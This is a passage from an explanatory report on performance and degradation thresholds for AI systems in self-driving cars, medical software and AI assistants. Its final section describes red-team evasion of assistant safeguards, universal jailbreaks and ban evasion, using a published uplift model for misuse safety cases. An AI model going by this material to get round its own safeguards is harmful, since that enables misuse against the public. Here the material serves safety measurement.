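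The Bayesian estimate responds more gradually than the indicator. When failures in ten operations rise from two to three, the indicator changes from satisfied to violated, but the estimated reliability falls only from 0.762 to 0.738. After the four failures, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.84, a range that includes the approved value. Denney and Pai's prototype software carries only averages through the model, so it gives the risk ratio of 1.49 without a range, which they plan to add. Until then, an operator should treat a ratio based on ten operations as a reason to collect more data or add a temporary precaution, not as a measured 49% increase in risk.

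### How accident-free operation hides a growing risk

The two relaxed barriers are an example of practical drift, the gradual departure of everyday operation from what the safety case describes. It usually starts with a sensible compromise, such as disengaging later to save time when the runway is wide and the weather is good. If nothing bad happens, the relaxed setting becomes normal and someone relaxes the next one. Denney and Pai compare it with keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but carries more risk. Practical drift comes from changes in the system or its use, unlike environmental drift, which comes from changes in the surroundings.

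The lack of accidents gives little protection against this. At an overrun probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, there is a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without an overrun, even though the risk is 15 times the approved level. The added risk may go unnoticed for years, although the faster traffic is visible every day.

Denney and Pai suggest calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line through the results. A rising line would reveal drift before an accident does, if each point is based on enough data. They also note that their example covers only one set of conditions, wet runways at dusk. If all operations were equally risky to begin with and nine-tenths take place in other conditions, a 15-fold increase in risk on wet runways at dusk multiplies the overall risk by 2.4.

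### Trading safety margins for performance

Trapp and Weiss (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that fixed safety margins have to assume the worst case, which makes autonomous systems too expensive to develop. They propose letting a system assess the current risk during operation, then adjust its safety margins and optimise its performance accordingly.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) develop this idea using the example of rules for the distance between cars. Engineers fix the rules' parameters during development. Human drivers often break such rules, so a car that follows them strictly may drive too cautiously, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. They propose that the car adjust the parameters continuously, based on how dangerous the situation is and how well its equipment is working.

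In one method, safety experts decide in advance which adjustments are permitted. A hay baler, for instance, may control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, but its maker doesn't know which tractor or sensors a farmer will use. The experts therefore approve several sets of conditions, each with the guarantees that follow from it. In the field, the machines exchange their guarantees, and the baler sets a maximum speed based on them.

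Denney and Pai object that trade-offs during operation may create the conditions for practical drift to start. They want the safety case to cover the worst credible outcome at all times. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a system that learns from accident-free days that it can follow other cars more closely. It is weaker against the baler, because experts have approved each setting and the evidence for it beforehand.

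The baler changes its speed during a job, while Denney and Pai revise the risk estimate between missions. An operator could therefore allow adjustments within an approved range and still compare the resulting risk with the approved baseline every month. Schneider and colleagues keep a conventional last layer of defence independent of the adjustable part, and they concede that nobody yet knows whether safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for ordinary software.

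### What failure-free operation can show

A record without accidents is evidence for a safety claim if it is long enough. US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. If a self-driving car had the same rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatality would be about e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*). This chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles, the distance the research organisation RAND calculated for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

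*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that this calculation ignores everything engineers knew before testing. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely every possible accident rate was before testing. Engineers rarely know enough to specify one, so they often choose a distribution for mathematical convenience. When the data contain few or no accidents, that choice can largely determine the result.

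Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as a confidence θ that the accident rate is no higher than a target ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim. If the claim is that the rate is at most *p*, and *p* is above ε, the lowest confidence after *n* failure-free miles is

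θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The worst-case prior places all the probability that the claim is false just above *p*. A much more dangerous car would probably have had an accident already, but a car only slightly worse than claimed is hard to distinguish from one that meets the claim.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before road testing, that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. They then need 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start with 10% confidence, they need 476 million, well over RAND's figure. However far the cars drive, this method never supports a claim that they are more than 100 times safer, because the engineers gave no reason to believe that.

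A single fatality drastically changes the result. The same method then requires about 1.56 billion miles in total, under the 90% assumption and with 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as the lowest achievable fatality rate. Under the worst prior, a safe car would now be almost perfect, so even one fatality is strong evidence that this car is not safe.

The method can also show how much of the earlier evidence still counts after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the 69 million the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version was assessed with a strong prior belief that it met its target, while the new one has only the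 weaker belief that it is no worse than the old.

Denney and Pai have not yet applied conservative Bayesian inference to their own model. For a target of one overrun per million taxi operations, the classical calculation requires about 3 million operations without an overrun. The conservative Bayesian calculation requires about 755,000, given 90% prior confidence in a rate 100 times lower than the target. Both numbers are far too large for detecting drift, so the operator still has to monitor the individual barriers.

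### When a cautious calculation is too optimistic

A risk estimate is conservative only for the question and data used to calculate it. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, is not the worst for another, such as the expected accident rate. Using the same prior for both leads to unjustified optimism.

Missing details in operating data can greatly change how much failure-free operation is needed to regain confidence after a failure, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its planned movement. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure makes no difference until a failure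 occurs. In one calculation, after a single failure, an assessor who knew its type needed about 1,000 times as many further failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence as one who knew only that a failure had occurred.

With weaker prior knowledge, the first assessor could never regain the lost confidence. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger, a single missed danger is overwhelming evidence that this monitor is not good. Where the log doesn't give the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value.

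They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. If an assessor has any doubt about it, confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A poor monitor can go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, so a long clean record may mean only that the car has met nothing difficult. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that confidence in a reliability limit can approach certainty when some failures are observed. This is probably because occasional failures make it less plausible that the whole test fell within one easy stretch.

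These results apply only while the software and its surroundings stay the same. A robotaxi company that releases an update every month can't simply add up its failure-free miles over five years.

### Adding machine-learning failures to the risk model

A risk model for an AI system must also include the chance that the AI is wrong at a particular moment. *ReSonAte* (2021) combined monitor outputs with hazard rates that engineers had measured at design time, and recalculated the risk in 0.3 milliseconds on average. Obtaining a probability of failure is harder than computing the risk quickly because, as Herd and colleagues note, monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated.

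Arshadizadeh and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in a simulated vehicle convoy. They feed the output of SafeML, the method that flags unusual images, into a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities). The network combines the flag with the speed limit the classifier reads, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and sensor quality. It assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

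When the vehicle was driving below the speed limit read by the classifier and SafeML raised no flag, "fully safe" was the most likely state, at 42%, and the probability of "critical ML failure" was 4%. When SafeML raised a flag, the probability of "critical ML failure" rose to 54% and the vehicle switched to a more cautious driving mode, even though its speed and distance looked normal. Without SafeML, the network could rate a speeding vehicle as fully safe if the classifier had misread the sign.

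SafeML also flagged some signs that the classifier had read correctly, and it missed some errors. Because the flag is either on or off, a slightly unusual image has the same effect on the network as a completely unrecognisable one. The 54% is the probability of a state in the network, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not relate it to a collision rate, so it can justify slowing down but an operator can't compare it with a performance limit.

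To revise the risk estimate, the operator needs to know how often the classifier misreads flagged and unflagged signs. Suppose an audit finds that it misreads 30% of flagged signs and 2% of the others. If the share of flagged signs rises from 3% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 2.8% to 4.8%. Engineers can put the new rate into a bow-tie diagram like Denney and Pai's and calculate a risk ratio, provided they repeat the audit when conditions change.

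## What regulators require and what operators have done on roads and in hospitals

A robotaxi company could calculate a lenient performance limit for itself, so it matters who else has to accept the number. The main new rules for driverless vehicles are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both of which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026. They share a technical basis but differ in legal force. UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which also recognise each other's approvals, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A global technical regulation is only a template. The United States, China and Canada can each decide whether to turn it into national law, and a country that decides against it must explain why in writing, according to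 NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote.

### Rules that leave the limit to the manufacturer

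Under both texts, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of audited processes that covers the vehicle's whole life. It must also write a safety case showing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation and from tests on tracks and public roads. Under the UN Regulation, a government's type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Countries that use the global technical regulation can appoint an assessor instead.

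Neither the global technical regulation nor the UN Regulation appears to limit how often a vehicle may fail. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the global technical regulation, only qualitative ones, such as a rule that the system's driving must not cause a collision. Most later changes to the UN Regulation were editorial. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists new paragraph numbers and amended specifications for fallbacks and data recording, but no performance limit. A manufacturer therefore has to derive its own limit and persuade the authority to accept it.

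The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' trade group, wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios. It told NHTSA that "competent and careful" has no defined baseline and that the draft doesn't explain how to show that a system matches it. The alliance also objected that no driving system can be guaranteed never to cause a collision, since sensors get blocked and braking takes distance.

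The alliance has a commercial interest in requirements its members can meet, but it is right about the missing baseline. Two companies could derive very different limits for illegal school-bus passes from the same standard if one counted the human drivers police catch and the other counted the much larger number that bus cameras record. However, the alliance also opposes rules about how companies manage safety internally. If regulators conceded this without setting any numbers, nobody outside a company would check how it chose its limits.

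The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day covers about 13 million hours a year, so it would average 1.3 deaths a year at this limit. The company would need over two years of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that the fleet was within the limit. By then it would have replaced the software many times, so it would still need limits on more frequent events.

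National laws may become more specific than the UN texts. At the January session where experts approved the drafts, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the global text with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Which events a manufacturer has to report

The UN rules are more specific about single events. Manufacturers have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft's criteria included whether someone needed medical attention and whether a vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers both too broad. A person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy might count as needing medical attention, and minor sensor damage can leave a driverless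 car unable to move.

A reporting threshold determines whether an operator must tell the authority about a single event, but it doesn't limit how many events are acceptable, as a performance limit would. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone meets neither the injury nor the towing test for reporting, even if the fleet does this every day.

Manufacturers may also count critical occurrences differently. Delta-V, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed, is one possible sign of a serious crash, but the UN rules on crash recorders contain no representative delta-V threshold for buses and heavy lorries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that the European Commission therefore proposed guidance that would allow, but not require, manufacturers to choose their own. If one lorry maker chose a low threshold and another a high one, their counts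 would not be comparable.

Another gap concerns fallbacks. A driverless car that can't continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually by stopping. Operators must report a failure to reach that condition, but SAE, an engineering standards body, argued in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the regulation does not require a report when the car reaches it in an unsafe place. On that reading, a robotaxi that stopped in the middle of a junction during a power cut would count as a successful fallback.

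According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), SAE also proposed guidance under which a degradation would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it posed one in the operational design domain. This test is circular, so the manufacturer would still have to decide what frequency is unacceptable. A guidance document went to the UN forum in November 2026, but the May draft was meant to explain the requirements without adding any.

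The next phase of the UN work may produce better indicators. In October, the European Commission presented research on two leading indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision. The researchers tested them on SHRP2, a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance indicator would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time and the time indicator about 83%, according to figures in document summaries from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). These results are useful for comparing fleets, but they don't show where to set a threshold. Crashes are so rare that a cut-off flagging even a tenth of normal driving would produce mostly false alarms.

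Some new cars use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. Japan's paper at the same session lists difficulties with finding root causes after an accident involving such a model. The model may also have no separate output for "there is a stop arm", which makes it harder to attach an indicator to the claim that the cameras recognise stop arms.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

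In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had recommended a published standard partly so that regulators could act when a vehicle's performance fell below an acceptable threshold. The draft statement in the UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes behaviours instead of rates. The behaviours include controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions.

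The department chose behaviours partly because members of the public described careful driving in terms of behaviours, and because examiners can test them before authorising a vehicle. Industry respondents had opposed a standard stricter than "careful and competent", partly because it wasn't measurable, but the draft doesn't give a rate for the standard it adopts either.

A driving test can't replace an error rate, because it can easily miss rare mistakes. If a car wrongly fails to give way at one pedestrian crossing in 1,000, it has a 90% chance of making no such mistake in a test with 100 crossings. A fleet of these cars that meets 100,000 crossings a day would make the mistake about 100 times daily.

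After authorisation, the law requires the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, including whether it is consistent with the principles. Regulators will also have powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance. The annual assessment can detect a decline only if somebody expresses the behaviours as rates.

*Safety Monitoring Framework*, by the British transport research company TRL, proposes dividing the monitoring work between the approval authority, the manufacturer and the operator. The authority assesses whether the vehicle can be monitored properly. The manufacturer then writes an operating manual that includes monitoring requirements, and the operator uses it to define its own duties in a "deployment safety case". This division also makes sense for thresholds, because the manufacturer knows how often its cameras miss a pedestrian and the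 operator knows how many pedestrians its cars will meet in the places and conditions where they run.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published criteria for deciding whether new driving software is ready for the road. Reviewers estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards and decide whether it is reasonable. The criteria describe methods of assessment and are general enough for other companies to use. They are not a list of limits, so an outsider can't use them to find out, for example, how many illegal school-bus passes Waymo would tolerate.

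For collision avoidance, Waymo has published a more definite baseline. It compares its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022, Waymo reported that in simulations based on real fatal crashes in Arizona, the model driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. The model is fixed, so the baseline doesn't drift from one release to the next, as it can when each release is compared with the previous one.

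This baseline is stricter than the one behind Waymo's best-known safety figures. The UK consultation cites the company's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, and notes that this suggests an improvement on the average driver, which is a lower standard than a careful driver.

Both comparisons concern crashes, and the school-bus fault had caused none. A software release could outperform the attentive driver in every simulated crash and still start moving too early beside a school bus. Testing before release also can't replace monitoring, because it covers only the situations engineers thought to include.

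### California's suspension of Cruise

The best-known withdrawal of a robotaxi fleet was not triggered by a preset rate. In August 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco while carrying a passenger. The next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, which limited it to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. This was a quick form of degraded operation, but it reduced only the exposure. Half as many cars have about half as many crashes because each remaining car is as dangerous as before.

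On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended before the car dragged the woman, and the department received the full recording only on 13 October. By that account, the regulator lacked the evidence it needed for half of the 22 days. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video. It stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country two days after the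 suspension.

In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. At those rates, the chance of seeing at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so a threshold on the collision rate could hardly have given a warning.

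For a failure like this, the operator needs a rule that a single event can trigger. The safety case might claim that a car that has hit a person always stays still until someone has confirmed where the person is. One counterexample would disprove the claim, and the operator could agree in advance that if one occurred, it would stop the fleet until it had found the cause. Engineers could also test the claim before any accident, for instance by staging collisions with dummies and checking whether the car stays still.

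### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls have been less drastic. In the United States, a software recall often means that the manufacturer updates the cars while they stay in service. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions, none of which had injured anyone. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, and Waymo had started to release improved software in November 2024, about six months before the recall.

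In the school-bus case, engineers responded to a rising rate of events, which is roughly what an alert threshold is for. But Waymo's chronology includes no preset limit, so nobody can tell whether deciding on a fix after 38 days was early or late.

A preset threshold would also help a company decide sooner whether it has a defect to report. A US manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA after it determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, but without an agreed limit it can spend weeks discussing whether a problem is serious enough to count as one. That discussion would be much shorter if the safety case already stated that more than 10 illegal passes per 10,000 buses was unacceptable.

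NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on driverless vehicles. Possible chapters include safety cases, data monitoring and continuous safety monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' document summaries. The agency plans to collect comments until at least 31 July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not oblige anyone to set a threshold.

### What the US medical regulator asks for

On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked which metrics people monitor, how they detect drift, what triggers a closer assessment and how they respond when performance falls. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was not guidance and did not express its expectations, so the request placed no new duty on manufacturers.

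The FDA has a more concrete tool for planned updates. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, the FDA approves certain changes in advance. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from new scanners.
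2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. This part includes the acceptance criteria that the new version has to meet.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

Suppose an AI tool finds 92% of fractures in X-rays, and the manufacturer's plan requires every new version to find at least 90%. If a retrained version finds only 88%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA accepted the 90% minimum beforehand, so the manufacturer can't lower it after seeing the result.

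The criterion also has to specify the size of the test. A version that really finds only 87% of fractures would still reach 90% in about one in eight tests of 200 fractures, but almost never in tests of 2,000. The manufacturer can also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 90%, which makes a small test harder to pass.

A change control plan is mainly a check on new versions. If a hospital buys different scanners and the share of fractures the existing version finds falls from 92% to 85%, the acceptance criterion for updates does not by itself take that version out of use. The obvious remedy is to apply the same criterion to versions already in service. A manufacturer that has told the FDA a new version must find 90% of fractures would struggle to explain why the old one may continue at 85%.

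The FDA's general reporting rules don't fill this gap. Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. But a doctor who overlooks a fracture because the AI did not mark it may never know that the AI was wrong. Even if the patient returns a month later with worse pain, the missed fracture looks like an ordinary error. Only someone who compares many X-rays with later diagnoses can see that the tool has become worse.

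### Hazard logs in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) ties health software to a hazard analysis more directly. Two mandatory standards apply, DCB0129 to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer.

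The hazard log lists what could go wrong, the possible causes, the effect on patients and the measures that control the risk. For an AI tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, one entry might read:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The AI puts an X-ray that shows cancer at the bottom of the queue |
| Possible cause | The hospital's new scanner produces images unlike the training data |
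| Effect | The patient starts treatment late |
| Control | A radiologist reads every X-ray within two days |
| Severity | Considerable |
| Likelihood | Low |

Staff then combine severity and likelihood in a matrix, which gives a risk rating from 1 to 5. The lowest ratings are acceptable, a middle rating is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical, and the highest ratings are unacceptable.

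The likelihood categories are descriptions rather than rates, so the matrix doesn't produce a performance limit like Pai's 12.4%. One hospital might call one misplaced cancer in 500 "low" and another "medium". To set a threshold, the safety officer has to decide which rate would move the hazard into the next category and write that number into the log.

The hospital can also use the log to identify thresholds unrelated to the AI's accuracy. In the example, a wrong position in the queue does little harm because a radiologist reads every image within two days. If staff shortages extend the wait to three weeks, the same error becomes much more dangerous, although the AI has not changed. The hospital could therefore set an alert threshold at a waiting time of three days, which it can measure every morning without knowing which patients have cancer.

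Two standards make sense because much of the risk is local. A manufacturer may not see the late vital signs and pending laboratory results that accompanied the declines in Kopanitsa's study. But a hospital with one scanner and a few cancers a month may need years to detect a decline that would be obvious in the combined data of 50 hospitals. The standards work best if the hospital tells the manufacturer about problems and the manufacturer passes on what it learns from other hospitals.

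### A sepsis alarm during the pandemic

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was producing too many false alerts. The model was developed by the software company Epic and is used in many US hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues, who described the decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, attributed the problem to changes in the hospital's patients.

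Wong and colleagues then counted alerts at 24 US hospitals, in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* the same year. After the first Covid cases arrived, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

A simple threshold could have detected this. In a hospital with 500 inpatients, 9% is 45 patients and 21% is 105. If the rate had stayed at 9%, the daily count would almost never have exceeded 70 by chance. A hospital with an alert threshold of 70 would have known of the change as soon as the count jumped, without having to confirm any cases of sepsis.

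However, the count alone does not show that the model is wrong. Covid patients were often very ill, and some of the extra alerts may have been useful. The hospital would have to check a sample of them before deciding whether to raise the model's cut-off, restrict the alerts to certain wards or switch them off. It could switch them off because nurses and doctors still looked for sepsis themselves, as they had before the hospital bought the model.

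A count of alerts should have a lower threshold as well as an upper one, because staff complain about too many alerts but are not prompted to complain when an alert fails to appear. Parikh and colleagues (2023) studied a model that identifies cancer patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them. During the pandemic, the model identified markedly fewer high-risk patients, possibly because patients had fewer blood tests, although its overall ability to rank patients by risk did not decline much.

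Kelly and colleagues could quickly adjust the cut-off for Google's breast-screening AI in London because they were running a planned study that did not affect care. The study gave them staff to monitor the numbers and the freedom to change the settings. But a busy hospital has to arrange for both in advance.

### Who sets the number, who sees the data and who can stop the system

The main differences between the sectors are these:

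| Sector | Who sets the performance limit | Who sees the data | Who can order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles under the UN Regulation | The manufacturer; an authority reviews the safety case | The manufacturer; the authority receives reports | The approval authority |
| US robotaxis | The company | The company; regulators receive crash reports | NHTSA through a recall; in California, the DMV through the permit |
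| US medical AI | The manufacturer; the FDA accepts the criteria for planned updates | The hospital has the outcomes; the manufacturer sees what hospitals share | The FDA through a recall; the hospital can stop using the tool |
| NHS software in England | The manufacturer and the hospital, through their hazard logs | The hospital and the manufacturer, each in part | The hospital; for medical devices, also the national regulator |

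In every sector the manufacturer or the user chooses the threshold, and the regulator at most reviews it. This is reasonable, since a regulator could not derive a separate limit for every camera and hospital ward. But it works only if the reviewer can see the derivation and has the expertise to challenge it.

Hospitals can usually withdraw a system much faster than a road regulator can, because they can switch off an alert the day they lose confidence in it, without proving a defect. A robotaxi company can stop its own fleet just as quickly, but it loses its income while the fleet is stopped. The regulator has no such conflict of interest, but it must first learn of the problem and then justify its order.

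A robotaxi company owns the cars, the software and the recordings, so it can calculate almost any rate it wants. Road regulators therefore need access to figures that already exist. In medicine, the manufacturer knows the model and the hospital knows what happened to the patients, so neither can calculate the miss rate alone. Medical regulators could do the most good by getting them to share data on patient outcomes.

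Those figures have to include exposure. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars have driven, so the agency can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. For school buses, if Waymo had to report every month how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally, NHTSA could check the rate against the limit in the safety case without waiting for a school district to complain.

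## Thresholds for deployed AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude usually run them on servers they control, so they can count almost everything the assistants do. However, a few people might try to use an assistant to prepare a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. The number of successful attacks matters most, but it may stay at zero until it is too late, so developers can't wait to measure a rate of successful attacks.

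To prevent such misuse, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate models that check requests and answers) and ban users who keep trying. These safeguards can weaken after release even if the model remains just as capable. A degradation threshold for an assistant is therefore mostly a limit on how weak the safeguards may become.

### Why safeguards fail differently from sensors

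A person who wants a forbidden answer can keep trying until something works, unlike fog, which hides a sign by chance. If safeguards blocked 99.9% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, a persistent user would have an even chance of success after about 700 attempts. Measuring how much effort people need to get past the safeguards is therefore more useful than measuring the share of requests blocked.

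Safeguards can also fail suddenly and for everyone when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that makes an assistant answer almost any request as if it had no safeguards. The effort needed to bypass the safeguards can fall from weeks to minutes overnight. The safeguards then cross every threshold at once, as with a bad software release.

Counting harms doesn't help either, because disasters, like collisions near school buses, are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of low risk.

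### A limit on expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a hypothetical developer to show how a threshold could be set despite these problems. The top claim of the developer's safety case is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a certain amount of expected harm, *T*, which the developer could measure in deaths or financial damage per year. In the terms used for the robotaxis, *T* is the performance limit. Clymer and colleagues leave its value to the developer.

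The developer can't measure expected harm directly, so it pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to the harm. The red team tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many each member fulfils and how long each one takes. A partly useful answer earns partial credit.

Some safeguards are easier to test separately. If the developer banned the testers' accounts, the testers would spend their time opening new ones. The developer therefore tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban.

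The red team has to be at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues want its members to have the same resources as real attackers, including methods that outsiders have published or sell, and to earn large bonuses for success. Members should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a problem that delays a release.

The safety case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It needs a separate claim that the assistant can't increase the risk in any other way, for instance by helping a skilled group. That claim rests on expert judgement, and a fall in the measured effort would not indicate whether it is still true.

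### From effort to expected damage

The developer then needs to know whether the effort is enough to deter people. Clymer and colleagues calculate this with what they call an uplift model. The uplift is the expected yearly damage with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected yearly damage without it. Each of these is the number of attempts per year, times the damage per successful attempt, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. In symbols,

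*U* = *a* × *D* × ∫ [*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*)] × *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage per success, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The chance of success after time *t* is *p*₁(*t*) with the safeguarded assistant and *p*₀(*t*) without any. (The equation printed in the paper for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for an unprotected assistant, but the paper's definitions call for *p*₀.)

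The red team's results determine *p*₁. Let *p*₂ be the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, *Q* the number of requests a person makes to it per day, and *E*(*r*) the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Then

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₂(*r*/*Q*).

This means that a person makes the same progress as with an unprotected assistant, but later, because evading the safeguards takes extra time.

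An invented example shows how this leads to a limit on the safeguards. Suppose 50 people a year attempt some kind of cyberattack, each success does $20 million of damage, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success once the person has finished the preparations. With an unprotected assistant, the preparations take 40 requests at two a day, or 20 days. The safeguards add 60 days. Most people give up long before that:

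| Assistant | Days needed | People who persist that long | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 10% | 1% | $10 million | – |
| Safeguards intact | 80 | 15% | 1.5% | $15 million | $5 million |
| Safeguards weakened | 50 | 30% | 3% | $30 million | $20 million |
| No safeguards | 20 | 60% | 6% | $60 million | $50 million |

If *T* is $20 million a year, the uplift reaches *T* when the preparations take 50 days. Evading the safeguards for 40 requests must therefore take at least 30 days. The developer can test this limit and could set an alert threshold at 45 days.

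The model depends on six assumptions, including that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time and that people make a fixed number of requests per day. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the six are false but that developers can make all of them conservative.

The most doubtful assumption behind a degradation threshold is that the number of attempts stays fixed. A widely reported jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the number of attempts doubled to 100 under the weakened safeguards, the expected damage would be $60 million, the same as if the original 50 people had faced no safeguards.

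The experts' estimates matter just as much. If they underestimated the damage per attack by a factor of five, the uplift with intact safeguards would be $25 million instead of $5 million, and the developer should not have released the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They still consider it more helpful than no model, but advise caution if the conclusion depends heavily on its details.

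Developers can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values. Clymer and colleagues warn that doing this too often risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. The errors multiply when a developer uses the most pessimistic value for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. If each value were three times too high, the estimated risk would be 27 times too high.

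### Why one month can be enough

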